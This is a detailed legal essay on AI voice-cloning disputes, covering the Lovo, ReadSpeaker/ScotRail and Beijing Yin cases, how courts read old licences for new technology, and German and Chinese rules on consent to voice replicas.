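| Copyright: playing Sage's original recording | Proceeds |
| Copyright: training on the recordings | Dismissed, with permission to amend |
| Copyright: the clones' output, and customers' use of it | Dismissed |
| False association and false advertising (federal Lanham Act) | Dismissed |
| Fraud | Dismissed |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed |

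Lovo argued that a few chat messages could not make an enforceable contract. New York requires a signed document for agreements that cannot be completed within a year, and a promise never to use recordings for anything else has no end date. Oetken agreed that the requirement applied but thought the messages could plausibly meet it. The messages described the recordings, the price and the limits on use. The senders had used screen names, but under New York law any symbol can serve as a signature if the sender intends to be bound.

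Lovo's better argument relied on Fiverr's terms of service, which let someone who buys a voice-over use it "forever and for any purpose" except commercials and broadcast advertising. Buyers who want to promote a product must pay for additional rights, and Lovo conceded that it had not bought them. But training a model is not advertising, and the terms, read on their own, seem to allow it.

The actors replied that the messages had replaced the general licence with a narrower one, and Oetken found this plausible. Lovo had said it would use Lehrman's recordings only for academic research and Sage's only for test scripts, and neither use includes building a commercial model. Oetken did not decide how the messages and Fiverr's terms fit together, which could depend on whether the parties accepted Fiverr's terms before or after the chats.

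This part of the ruling helps people who ask questions and get written answers. An actor who had sold the same recordings on Fiverr without asking anything would have had only the standard terms to rely on, and so a much weaker contract claim against training.

Oetken dismissed the actors' fraud claim because, in New York, a person who makes a promise in a contract without meaning to keep it has broken the contract but has not usually committed a separate fraud. Fraud requires a false statement about a present fact, such as the company's finances. The actors also had a problem with damages, because Lovo had paid the agreed fees and fraud victims in New York can recover what they lost, but not what they might have earned had nobody deceived them.

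The law therefore treated the false purpose as a question of scope. Lovo's alleged wrong was going beyond what the actors had permitted, whether or not it had planned to do so when it wrote the messages. The actors therefore do not have to prove what Tom Lee was thinking in October 2019, and a company that lied from the start faces the same contract claim as one that changed its mind.

### A right in the voice itself

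Contracts bind only the people who make them, but the actors' broadest surviving claim did not require one. Sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law let people sue anyone who uses their name, picture or voice in New York for advertising or trade without their written consent. Whether the company deceived them is irrelevant to this claim. The company must show written consent to the use, and a message promising internal research does not provide it.

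Lovo's main defence was that these sections don't cover digital replicas of living people. In 2021 New York added a section on digital replicas of the dead, and Lovo inferred that legislators had meant to leave out the living. Oetken disagreed because New York's highest court had already held in *Lohan v. Take-Two* (2018) that a computer-generated image can count as a person's portrait, so the living needed no new section. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait". The invented names didn't defeat the claim either, because it depends on whether people can recognise the voice.

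Claims under section 51 also expire one year after the first publication, and Lovo had been using the voices publicly for much longer. However, a new publication can restart that period. Oetken thought this exception plausibly applied to software that keeps producing new clips, unlike a photograph or an old commercial, which stays the same.

These sections fit a replica much better than they fit general training. If Lovo had only included Lehrman's files in the training data for a large model that never produced a voice like his, Lehrman would have had trouble showing that anyone had used his voice in trade.

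The consumer protection claim survived because Lovo told subscribers they were getting full commercial rights to whatever they made. This was allegedly misleading, since the Civil Rights Law might make those subscribers liable to Lehrman and Sage. The actors could sue over the promise as competitors who had lost customers. They could not bring a consumer protection claim over what Lovo had told them on Fiverr, because they were selling to Lovo and weren't its consumers.

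The actors were less successful under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. They argued that the clones would make people think the actors were associated with Lovo. Oetken accepted that a voice can work like a trademark and that its owner need not be famous. But a trademark identifies where a product comes from, and these actors' voices were the product. He compared the case to an earlier one about a baseball calendar that included photographs of Babe Ruth. Ruth was famous, but the photographs were part of the calendar's content and did not indicate who had made it.

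He also worried about how a trademark in a working voice would affect other actors. A newcomer who happened to sound like Lehrman could face a lawsuit, because the Lanham Act does not require intent to copy. People can also sell trademark rights, so an actor who sold hers could lose control of her own voice. In one case he cited, a society to which Jacques Cousteau had assigned his rights stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business.

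The false advertising claim failed partly because Lovo advertised the voices as clones and never pretended that customers were hiring the actors.

### Copyright in the sounds

Under the copyright rulings, playing a short clip of Sage's real recording to investors may have infringed her copyright, but selling a clone that could say anything in her voice did not, because copyright in a sound recording covers only the particular sounds in it.

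Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act gives the owner of the copyright in a sound recording the right to duplicate the actual sounds in it and to rearrange or remix them. These rights do not cover a new recording made entirely of different sounds, even if they "imitate or simulate" the original ones. A band can therefore record a note-for-note cover, however closely it matches the original, without infringing the copyright in the recording, although it may need permission to use the song.

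Oetken applied the same rule to software. When a customer typed a sentence and "Sally Coleman" read it, the result contained new sounds and none of Sage's recorded ones. The actors were in effect asking for copyright in their voices, which copyright law does not protect. He contrasted this with a case about a company that converted CDs into MP3 files. Those files were copies because they reproduced the same performance as exactly as possible. He did not decide how the rule would apply if a clone perfectly regenerated an existing recording, including its words, because nobody claimed that Lovo's had.

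Lovo appeared to concede that its 2020 presentations included part of Sage's real recording. The basic Fiverr licence did not cover promotion, so Lovo needed a permission it had not bought.

Training falls between these two cases, because a company has to process the original files even if nothing it sells contains them. The actors lost this claim at first because they alleged only that Lovo used their voices "to train" its software, Genny. They didn't explain what training was, so Oetken could not tell which exclusive right Lovo had allegedly infringed. He added that fixing the problem might be "even straightforward".

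### The amended training claim

The actors filed a more detailed complaint on 31 July 2025. They couldn't inspect Lovo's software, so they relied on published descriptions of how such systems work. Their lawyers, Pollock Cohen LLP, summarise the result in *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Sixth Cause of Action* (2025).

According to this account, Lovo first turned each recording into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. It then trained a neural network to connect text with the features of a voice, in one of two ways. The first uses two models, one that generates speech and one that classifies clips as human or artificial. The second adjusts a single model to make the original recordings as probable as possible under it. The actors allege that both methods duplicate the recordings hundreds of thousands of times or more,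 and that Lovo also built a separate network for each of their voices.

Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss this version too, arguing that the actors were guessing, since neither of the two blog posts they cited showed that Lovo had used these methods. Lovo's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2025) adds that the complaint never directly alleges that Lovo itself copied the recordings hundreds of thousands of times. This criticism of the wording has some merit, but Oetken had expressly allowed the actors to rely on general information about AI because only Lovo knew the details.

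Lovo argued that a spectrogram is not a copy, because copyright in a recording protects sounds and a spectrogram is a chart that makes no sound. The actors answered that the chart captures every aspect of the recording, so a listener would hear no difference if someone converted it back to audio. They added that if changing the format were enough to escape copyright, anyone could copy a podcast by converting the file.

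Both sides overstate their case. The spectrograms that speech models commonly use merge neighbouring frequencies and discard some information about the timing of the sound waves. Software has to estimate the missing detail when it turns a spectrogram back into audio, so the result can be very close to the original but not identical. But section 114(b) covers copies that "directly or indirectly recapture the actual sounds", and the word "indirectly" makes it hard to say that a spectrogram could never qualify. Lovo maintained that even a spectrogram from which someone could rebuild the exact recording would not be a copy of its sounds.

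Lovo also argued that any audio the model produced during training was just another imitation, which Oetken had already held lawful. The actors replied that his ruling concerned the finished clones, and that a chart of the original recording is not an output in any ordinary sense. That reply seems right about the charts, but it is weaker for the practice speech a model generates as it learns, which also consists of new sounds.

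Lovo's last defence was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Lovo argued that training was a new purpose, and that the public would never hear the copies. It also argued that the recordings had no market to damage, because the actors themselves said they had made them only for Lovo's internal or academic use.

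Pollock Cohen LLP called part of this argument absurd because Lovo was relying on the purpose it had stated to the actors, when their complaint was that this statement was false. On the market, the actors argued that Lovo had sold cheap substitutes for the two of them. They distinguished *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a California judge had compared training on books to teaching schoolchildren to write, on the ground that Lovo had sold copies of two existing narrators rather than teaching new ones.

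That is a strong point about the harm to the actors, but it may not settle the legal question. The fourth fair use factor concerns the market for the copyrighted recordings, while the clones mostly threaten future work. Section 114(b) lets competitors sell imitations of a recording, so Lovo could argue that losses from lawful imitation shouldn't count against it. The actors could answer that a human mimic doesn't need to copy 104 files first. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another California judge suggested that a flood of competing works could often defeat fair use, although Meta won that case on the evidence before him.

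### Bankruptcy before a ruling

Oetken had scheduled a hearing on the training claim for 16 June 2026. On 27 May Lovo filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells a company's assets and pays its creditors. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that such a filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company and any attempt to take control of its property. Oetken paused the case the next day, according to *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026) from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright lawsuits. The pause is the latest event in the site's case history, which records no settlement.

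According to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026), Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities figure seems to include little or nothing for the actors' claims. Even if the actors win, they may have to share the remaining assets with other creditors, and with other voice actors if the case becomes a class action. According to the complaint, Lovo claimed in early 2023 to have more than two million customers.

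The automatic halt protects Lovo but generally not those customers. Under the Civil Rights Law, Lehrman could in principle still sue a business that published an advertisement in Kyle Snow's voice, whatever Lovo had told it about commercial rights. He would first have to find the business, and he would have to sue within a year of publication.

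## Broad contracts and technology nobody had foreseen

Lehrman and Sage could show a court the messages in which Lovo limited its use of their recordings. Many performers have only a standard contract, drafted by the buyer, that grants broad rights and doesn't mention AI. If nobody lied about the purpose, the dispute is over whether that general wording covers AI training or synthesis.

### Gayanne Potter and the voice on the train

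Gayanne Potter is a Scottish voice-over artist who has recorded advertisements for Apple, Estée Lauder and B&Q. In 2021 she read scripts for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish company that sells text-to-speech software. According to The Scotsman's *'Violated'* (2025), she understood that the software would read out translated text that people pasted into ReadSpeaker's website and would help people with visual impairments. Brady reports in *'AI stole my voice'* that she accepted "standard terms" that gave ReadSpeaker the rights in the recordings. The contract ruled out pornographic uses.

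Two years later a friend sent her a link to ReadSpeaker's website. The company was selling a Scottish voice called Iona, illustrated with an AI-generated picture of a red-haired woman in a glen. Potter told BBC News, in *'Stop using my voice'*, that she was "absolutely certain" the voice was hers. She asked ReadSpeaker to stop using it and offered to repay her fee, but the company refused. In May 2025 she learned from a news story that ScotRail, Scotland's state-owned train operator, had put Iona on its trains. ScotRail said she should take the matter up with ReadSpeaker.

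ReadSpeaker answered that it had a "very clear contract" allowing it to "use... synthesised voices for businesses and organisations", according to Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice* (2025), which carried a Sky News report. If those words come from the contract, it provided for synthetic speech, whether or not it mentioned AI, and for use by organisations, which include train operators such as ScotRail.

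Potter replied, "You cannot consent to something that doesn't exist." This argument from unforeseeable technology fits her case rather badly, because by her own account she knew she was recording for text-to-speech software, which by its nature produces sentences the speaker never read. Companies had been building such voices from actors' recordings for many years before 2021. She seems not to have expected the range of customers.

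She has better evidence on that point. Sky News saw correspondence in which ReadSpeaker appeared to assure her agents that it would never sell the recordings. ReadSpeaker could say that it literally kept this promise, since a customer can buy a synthetic voice without receiving the recordings. But an agent who asks for such an assurance presumably wants to keep control of the voice, and selling a clone to any business that wants one defeats that purpose. How much the correspondence counts would depend on the rest of the contract, for instance whether it has a clause cancelling earlier assurances.

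Equity, the British performers' union, took up her case. Liam Budd, a union official, said that making digital replicas under contracts that pre-date generative AI, or that were not drafted explicitly for that purpose, was "extremely exploitative". This standard is stricter than ordinary contract law, because general wording would never be enough, even if both sides clearly understood it to cover replicas. Budd also said that such replicas would infringe performers' data protection rights.

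Potter's lawyers had already complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, in February 2025. It declined the complaint because ReadSpeaker was based in Sweden and had no customers using the voice in the UK. Brady reports that this decision came before ScotRail bought Iona. But ScotRail told The Scotsman in May 2025 that Iona had been making supplementary announcements on some of its trains for ten months. If ScotRail's dates are right, it was already using the voice when Potter's lawyers complained.

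She had little else to rely on in British law. Jennifer Cass, a partner at the law firm Dentons, told BBC News that the UK had no protection for image and voice. But the government, responding to Caulfield's petition *Strengthen copyright laws on our voices*, listed intellectual property, data protection, criminal and online safety law as partial protections. It accepted that these generally depend on how someone uses a replica or the harm it causes, not on the lack of permission alone, and promised a consultation in 2026. In May 2026 Equity's general secretary said he was very confident that ministers were serious about a framework of personality rights, according to Morning Star's *Tax reliefs for AI companies with union agreements ‘potentially transformative’* (2026).

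Political pressure worked faster. ScotRail had said it had no plans to remove Iona, but after people raised the dispute with ministers and in the Scottish Parliament, the government's transport agency announced that ScotRail would bring in another voice "as soon as practicable" (BBC News, *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains*). The replacement arrived in December 2025. It is also a synthetic ReadSpeaker voice, but ScotRail employee Vannessa Sloan made the recordings for this purpose over 18 sessions, according to Wilson (2025), *New Voice for ScotRail Announcements*. ScotRail planned to extend it to the rest of its trains in 2026.

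Potter's dispute with ReadSpeaker continued. ReadSpeaker was still offering Iona for sale on its website when Russell reported the change in *ScotRail has new AI announcer after 'stolen voice' row*.

### Two similar cases

Greg Marston, a British voice actor, came across a clone of his voice in 2023. The Financial Times reported that he had signed a contract in 2005 giving IBM perpetual rights to his voice, and that IBM could sell the voice to other companies. Tech Newsday's *AI voice cloning threatens livelihoods of voice actors, others* dates the recording to 2003 and adds that a clone called "Connor" appeared on the Wimbledon website. Marston had assumed that IBM would use only the words he read. IBM said it was discussing his concerns with him.

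Speech synthesis existed in 2005 too, but it mostly joined up short pieces of recorded sound, and the results were much less convincing. So Marston has a slightly better claim than Potter that the technology changed after he signed. He writes in RadioToday's *Views from the studio… Artificial voices in a human world* (2026) that he opposes AI only when it replaces people and their jobs.

The Canadian voice actor Bev Standing sued TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, in May 2021 over the app's text-to-speech voice. In 2018 she had recorded about 10,000 sentences for the Institute of Acoustics, a Chinese state-backed research body, for use in translations. She said nobody had permission to resell the recordings or use them in other applications, according to The Financial Gazette's *Actor sues TikTok for using her voice in viral tool*. Her contract's terms were not public when she sued, according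 to Goodmans' *TikTok Allegedly Used Canadian’s Voice for Narration Feature Without Permission*, and nobody had explained how TikTok got the recordings. So her case may have been about a narrow contract that someone ignored.

TikTok changed the voice soon after she sued, and it agreed to settle in September 2021. Her lawyer told Kastrenakes of The Verge that the payment was confidential. TikTok never admitted using her voice, but the settlement included a licence to use it in future, according to the Daily Dot. Because the case settled, the court did not rule on how to read an old voice contract.

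### How American courts read old grants

The closest precedents come from copyright. When films moved from cinemas to television and then to videocassettes, and when books moved to screens, each change raised the question of whether an old contract covered the new medium. American courts have disagreed about which party should bear the risk of not having foreseen the new medium.

| Case | What the contract granted | New use | Result |
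|---|---|---|---|
| *Cohen v. Paramount* (1988) | Use of a song in a film for cinemas and television | Videocassettes | Not covered |
| *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998) | Use of Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* in the film *Fantasia* | Videocassettes and laserdiscs | General wording covered it, but a dispute over another clause went back for trial |
| *Random House v. Rosetta Books* (2002) | The right to "print, publish and sell" novels "in book form" | E-books | Probably not covered, so no preliminary injunction for the publisher |

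The licences in the first two cases began with almost the same words, letting the film-makers record the music "in any manner, medium or form". In *Cohen*, however, the 1969 licence then listed where the public could see the film, including cinemas and television but not home video. The composition's owner also kept every right that the licence did not grant. The appeals court reasoned more broadly that, because home video recorders were unknown when the parties signed, the film company could not have bargained or paid for the right to sell cassettes. The court also thought that copyright law's purpose of protecting authors counted against reading the licence generously.

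Stravinsky's 1939 licence to Disney, for which he received $6,000, had a similar reservation of rights. Disney's video release in 1991 brought in more than $360 million. The appeals court in New York nevertheless refused to favour either authors or licensees. It asked which reading of the contract was more reasonable, and found that "any manner, medium or form" most naturally included video. Anyone who wanted an exception, it held, should have negotiated for one. The judges admitted that shutting authors out of unforeseen profits was "not an altogether happy solution", but thought it worse to take away rights that the contract had reasonably conveyed. They also noted that a small market for watching films at home already existed in 1939, which made the case an imperfect test of unforeseeable technology.

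*Random House* shows that the same neutral method can favour authors. The publisher's contracts with William Styron, Kurt Vonnegut and Robert B. Parker covered their novels "in book form". The trial judge found that this phrase ordinarily meant printed pages, partly because the contracts dealt separately with other formats. In 2002 the appeals court upheld his refusal to grant a preliminary injunction, without finally deciding what the contracts meant. The companies later settled.

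A clause that mentions future technology strengthens the licensee's case. In *Platinum Record v. Lucasfilm* (1983), a contract let the producers of *American Graffiti* show the film, with its licensed songs, "by any means or methods now or hereafter known". The court held that this wording covered home video, even if nobody had home video in mind.

All these contracts granted rights in a work, such as a song or a novel, and the new medium delivered the same work. A viewer with a cassette of *Fantasia* heard the same performance of Stravinsky's music as the audience in 1940. Iona, by contrast, reads sentences that Potter never recorded. The cases help interpret a phrase such as "all media", but they don't establish that a grant of rights in a recording includes rights in the speaker's voice.

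An older case is a little closer to AI reuse because it concerned a person's own performance. The boxer Al Ettore fought Joe Louis in 1936 and sold the right to film the fight. Television stations showed the film more than a decade later, and in *Ettore v. Philco* (1956) an appeals court held that he had not sold the television rights, because the parties had not contemplated television. Unlike AI synthesis, though, the broadcasts showed a fight that had taken place.

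### The German rules

Under section 31(5) of the German Copyright Act, if a contract does not individually name the types of use it permits, the purpose both parties had in mind determines which uses are allowed. General words such as "all types of use" therefore add little. A publisher that acquires a manuscript to print it gets the rights it needs for printing, and the author keeps the rest unless the contract shows otherwise.

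A publisher can get round this rule by naming more uses. In a 2012 case on Axel Springer's standard terms for freelance journalists, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that section 31(5) is a rule for interpreting contracts, not a ground for striking out clauses. So a long list that included "training of AI systems" could cover that use even though "all media" would not. Authors may not read the whole list, but the rule at least requires the publisher to state the uses it wants.

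Section 31a deals with types of use that were unknown at the time of the contract. From 1966 to 2007 authors could not grant such rights at all. Archives and broadcasters found it hard to track down old contributors whenever a new format appeared, and since 2008 authors have been able to grant rights for unknown uses under these conditions:

- The contract must be in writing, except where the author gives everyone a free, non-exclusive licence.
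- The author can revoke the grant until three months after the company sends notice of the planned new use to the author's last known address.
- The author cannot waive the right to revoke in advance, but loses it by agreeing on payment after learning of the new use.
- Once the new use begins, the author is entitled to separate fair payment for it under section 32c.

These rules protect authors, but a narrator is usually a performer. The Act also applies the purpose rule in section 31(5) to performers, but not the right to revoke. Performers instead have a right under section 79b to separate fair payment for uses that were unknown when they signed. Somebody who reads out thousands of unconnected sentences for a speech company may not count as a performer, because the Act protects performances of works.

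The rules on unknown uses would be of little help to Potter, even if German law governed her contract, because text-to-speech was a known use in 2021. She would do better to rely on the purpose rule and her agents' correspondence, though ReadSpeaker would reply that its contract named synthesised voices for businesses.

### One clause in two legal systems

Suppose Ruth kept the copyright in her audiobook and signed this clause in 1990: "The narrator grants the publisher the right to reproduce, distribute and exploit the Recording in all media now known or hereafter devised." (Had she transferred the copyright outright, the publisher could copy the files as their owner and would not need the clause for that.)

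An American court would probably first ask whether training is a way to "reproduce" or "exploit" the recording. The publisher can argue that a software company has to copy the files to train on them, that licensing them for money is exploitation, and that the contract expressly covers future inventions. Under *Boosey & Hawkes*, Ruth should have negotiated an exception if she wanted one. She can answer that "media" are ways of bringing a recording to an audience, and nobody listens to a training copy. On this reading, the clause covers streaming but not training, however new either is. *Cohen* gives her some support, because the publisher could not have paid for a use that neither side could imagine. But "exploit" is very broad, and the publisher seems to have the stronger argument.

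The clause gives the publisher much less support for making a replica of the narrator's voice, because it covers only "the Recording", and the words "hereafter devised" only extend that grant to new media. As in the Lovo case, the publisher would need separate permission to use her voice. A release for "the narrator's voice and likeness, for any purpose, in all media now known or hereafter devised" would be far more dangerous for her, although some states now void vague replica clauses by statute.

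In Germany the same clause would probably not cover training, because it doesn't mention training and the shared purpose in 1990 was to sell a reading of a novel. Those two facts would usually be enough for Ruth to win in court, unless a copyright exception let the software company copy the files without anyone's permission. If the court found that she and the publisher had meant to include every future use, she could not revoke the grant as the novel's author could, but she could ask for separate payment. Whether training counts as a distinct "type of use" is unsettled. German courts usually require a use to be technically and economically independent of others, and selling files to AI developers looks like a separate market.

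To object to a replica of her voice, Ruth would rely on her general right of personality, which protects the voice in Germany. In 2025 a Berlin court applied this right when it ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 for using an AI imitation of the actor known for dubbing Bruce Willis. Permission under a copyright clause is not consent to a replica. A German publisher with Ruth's 1990 contract would therefore probably need to ask her for both uses, while an American publisher might need to ask only for the replica.

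### Terms that change afterwards

A company whose contract is too narrow can try to widen it after people have handed over their data. Online services often reserve the right to change their terms, and users rarely read the new version.

In February 2024, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using people's data for AI training and tell them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms or privacy policy. The warning created no new rule, but it drew on earlier cases. In 2004, the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses for children. The company had promised not to pass on customers' information, then rented it to marketers and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. In 2023, the FTC brought a similar case against the genetic testing company 1Health,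 which had expanded the range of companies it could share customers' existing data with.

The changes in these cases were a problem because they applied to old data. A company can generally offer new terms for future uploads, and people who dislike them can stop uploading. But people can't as easily take back a genetic sample or ten years of photographs that they handed over relying on the earlier promise.

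In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company had posted new contract terms on its website without telling an existing customer. A federal appeals court held that the new terms did not bind him, because people have no duty to keep checking a website for changes to a contract they have already made. New terms are more likely to be enforceable if the company gives clear notice, especially if customers then click to accept.

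*Pierce v. Photobucket* concerns a more doubtful kind of notice. Photobucket has hosted people's pictures since 2003, and in 2024 its chief executive told Reuters that it was in talks to license its 13 billion photos and videos for AI training. In December 2024 users brought a proposed class action in federal court in Colorado. They allege that Photobucket emailed the owners of dormant accounts, inviting them to reactivate their accounts or to download or delete their pictures, and that every option led to a page where they had to accept new terms. They also allege that Photobucket treated people who did nothing for 45 days as having agreed to its policy on biometric data, which includes measurements of faces.

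If the allegations are true, even someone who wanted to delete everything had to accept the terms first. Treating silence as agreement is hard to defend here, because someone who hasn't used their account for ten years may no longer check the email address attached to it. O'Neill's point that people often fail to object because they haven't noticed applies especially to such users.

When a company changes its terms to cover AI training, the change can also be evidence that the old terms did not cover it. If "all media" already included training, the company would not need to ask people to accept new terms. Companies can reply that lawyers often spell out rights their clients already have, and that punishing companies for this would encourage vague terms. That reply is fair if the company explains the change and lets people refuse, but weaker if it describes the change as a routine update.

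### Certainty, price and reliance

Developers and publishers have good reasons, including certainty, for wanting courts to enforce broad grants as written. A film or audiobook may include contributions from dozens of people, some of whom have died or cannot be found, and a new use may be impossible if every old contract needs renegotiating. The public can also lose access to work. After the US Supreme Court ruled in *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001) that publishers had put freelancers' articles into electronic databases without the necessary rights, the Times said it would remove about 115,000 articles.

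Price is another reason to enforce a broad grant. A buyer who acquires every future use takes a risk, since most recordings never earn anything in a new medium, and may pay more for the wider grant. Performers who would rather have money now than a share of uncertain future earnings benefit from being able to sell on those terms. If courts later narrow the grant, buyers will offer less to the next performer. Buyers also rely on what they have bought. ReadSpeaker says it has a clear contract, and it has presumably spent money developing Iona and sold the voice to customers who had no reason to expect a dispute.

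The argument about price depends on somebody having priced the future use and on performers knowing what they are selling. Nobody could have estimated the value of a convincing voice clone in 1990, and a standard form gives little sign that anyone tried. Equity's *Stop AI Stealing the Show* (2023) reports that most performers do not fully understand their rights before signing employment contracts, and that buyers often ask them to sign confidentiality agreements without full information about the job. Equity campaigns for performers, so it is not a neutral source, but Potter's surprise at the terms she had accepted fits its description.

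Publishers can also get certainty without vague wording. Since 2023 at the latest, they have known about voice cloning and have been able to ask for it by name, as Equity wants. That makes broad grants harder to defend in new contracts than in old ones. For old contracts, the case for protecting those who relied on a broad grant depends on the use. ScotRail began replacing Iona on its trains about seven months after the dispute became public, which suggests a customer can give up a replica without great hardship. A developer that has trained a general model on thousands of old audiobooks would find it much harder to give up one narrator's contribution.

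One possible compromise, based on the German system, is to let the old grant stand but pay the performer separately when an unforeseen use begins. This would suit a narrator who mainly wants a share of the money from training, but it would not satisfy Potter, who offered to give her fee back.

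## Who can pass on a person's permission

Lovo and ReadSpeaker dealt directly with the actors they recorded. The software company that cloned Ruth's voice never dealt with her directly. It got her files from her publisher, so any permission it has to imitate her must have come through the publisher too.

Nobody can give what they do not have, a principle lawyers call *nemo dat quod non habet*. If Ruth let the publisher sell her reading and nothing more, neither the publisher's contract with the software company nor that company's contracts with its customers can add a right to synthesise her voice. Everyone in the chain may have signed proper documents and paid a fair price without having Ruth's permission for that use.

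A person can still allow others to pass on their permission. Ruth could have agreed that the publisher "and anyone it chooses" may imitate her voice. If the publisher then authorized another company to do so, it would be using a power she had given it. What a later company may do therefore depends on which uses she permitted and whether she let the publisher pass that permission on.

### Yin v. Company A

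On 23 April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court decided a case very like Ruth's. Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China’s Beijing Internet Court Recognizes Personality Rights in Generative AI Case* reports that a friend told Yin, a voice actor, that recordings in her voice were circulating on several well-known apps. The recordings included online audiobooks, according to China Daily's *SPC upholds voice rights, curbs AI misuse* (2025). Yin traced the voice to a text-to-speech product on a platform she had never worked for, and sued five companies.

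One of them, a media company, had hired Yin to make sound recordings and owned the copyright in them. It then signed a data agreement that let a software developer use, copy and modify the audio for commercial or other purposes. The developer built a synthetic voice from one of the recordings and sold it through another company's cloud platform. A purchasing company ordered the voice for the platform where Yin found it. That platform's operator, the reseller, connected its software to the developer's product and offered the voice to its users unaltered.

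The Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025) ("Typical cases involving artificial intelligence") summarises the outcome. Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's account covers the defences.

| Company | Main defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recording company | It owned the rights in the recordings, and everyone had signed agreements and paid fees | Had to pay, jointly with the developer |
| Developer | It had authorisation, and nobody could identify Yin from an AI voice | Had to pay and apologise |
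| Cloud platform | It only provided the platform | No liability |
| Purchasing company | It neither made nor used the voice | No liability |
| Reseller | It bought the voice in good faith through normal channels | Had to apologise |

The judges first had to decide whether the synthetic voice was legally Yin's. They held that a person's rights in her voice extend to an AI voice if the general public, or the public in a relevant field, can connect it with her from its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. They listened to the product in court and found it highly consistent with her voice. They also took into account that the developer had used only her recordings.

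A watermark does not cut the connection between a synthetic voice and a real person, although the reseller had argued that it does. It can at most show people that a clip is synthetic, and they may still recognise whose voice the software is imitating.

The recording company's defence failed because its copyright did not include a right to let others use Yin's voice in AI. The data agreement therefore could not authorise the developer's use of the voice, although it was broad and the developer had paid for it. The court did not need to decide what "commercial purposes" meant in that agreement, because Yin was not a party to it and had not given informed consent to the use.

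This result follows quite closely from a rule about pictures. Article 1019 of the Chinese Civil Code, reproduced in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025), bars the owner of the rights in a portrait from publishing, copying or exhibiting it without the consent of the person portrayed. Article 1023 applies the rules on likeness to voices, with any necessary changes. English law has no such right, and the claims it does allow mostly help famous people, according to Linklaters' *(Court) actions speak louder than words*.

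Nobody appealed, and in May 2025 the Supreme People's Court named *Yin* a "typical case", which signals that lower courts should decide similar cases the same way.

The decision leaves the question of general training largely open. The court's reasoning depended on the developer having built a recognisable voice from one person's recording. If the developer had added the same recording to 50,000 hours of other people's speech and sold only invented voices, Yin would have had no recognisable voice to present as evidence.

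### The award and the apology

Yin asked for 600,000 yuan, and the court ordered the recording company and the developer to pay her 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) between them. According to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the court considered the circumstances of the infringement, the price of similar products and how often people had played the voice. The court chose the amount at its discretion, so the award does not set a standard price for cloned voices.

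The reseller was not at fault, so it did not have to pay damages. It did not know that the developer lacked permission, it had paid a reasonable price, and it had reason to assume that the product was authorised. But it had used Yin's voice without her consent, and the court treated an apology as a remedy for that. Article 1000 of the Civil Code requires an apology to be proportionate to the act and its effects. The recording company was at fault but did not have to apologise, apparently because Yin had asked only the developer and the reseller to do so. The court did not need to order anyone to stop, since the companies had already withdrawn the product.

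In China, as in many countries, people who buy goods in good faith and at a fair price can sometimes keep them even if the seller had no right to sell. The reseller got less protection from its good faith. It did not have to pay, but the voice was still unauthorised. A buyer who keeps using such a voice after the actor complains can no longer claim ignorance, and might well have to pay.

The rule protects customers, who usually cannot inspect an actor's contract. But the actor bears the loss if the companies at fault have no money, which may happen to Lehrman and Sage now that Lovo is bankrupt. New York's Civil Rights Law puts more of that risk on customers, who can owe damages even if they acted innocently, and punitive damages as well if they knew about the problem. Customers therefore have more reason to demand proof of consent, or at least a promise that the seller will cover their losses.

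### The Chengdu ruling

In December 2024 a court in Chengdu rejected a claim that looked similar. A professional voice actor had found that "Meng Shuai", a synthetic voice in an app, sounded very much like him. According to the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk, he submitted four voiceprint reports that put the similarity at between 88% and 95%. The app's developer submitted two that put it at 63% and 65%, and said it had created a new voice from open-source or properly licensed data and had not cloned anyone.

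The judges compared samples in court and heard similarities, but did not think the general public would connect "Meng Shuai" with the actor. They gave the voiceprint reports no weight. They held that, without proof of infringement, the actor had to tolerate similarity between voices "within reasonable limits". Neither side appealed.

The two rulings differ on recognisability and proof, not on consent. In Beijing, the developer admitted using Yin's recording, so the judges had to ask who had permitted it. The Chengdu court never established whether the developer had used the actor's recordings, and did not make the developer disclose its training data. Once the court decided that the voice was not recognisably his, it had no reason to ask who had given permission. Nothing in the ruling suggests that a recording company could have given permission on his behalf.

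The Chengdu court set a higher standard of recognisability than the Beijing test, which requires only that people in a relevant field can identify the voice. An advertising producer, for example, might recognise an actor whose name most listeners don't know. Marks & Clerk object that a test based on the general public would leave most voice actors unprotected, since few are famous. That objection seems right, because unknown actors also lose work to clones, and the people who would have hired them are the ones who know their voices.

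Marks & Clerk are less convincing when they criticise the court for ignoring the voiceprints, which they regard as objective evidence. A similarity score means little unless we know how strangers with similar voices score in the same test, because it is not the probability that two clips come from the same person. The two sides' reports differed by more than 20 percentage points on what were supposed to be the same two voices. Courts also need to tolerate some similarity because, as Judge Oetken said in the Lovo case, a newcomer may happen to sound like an established actor. It would have been better to settle the matter by finding out what the developer had trained on, which only the developer could have shown.

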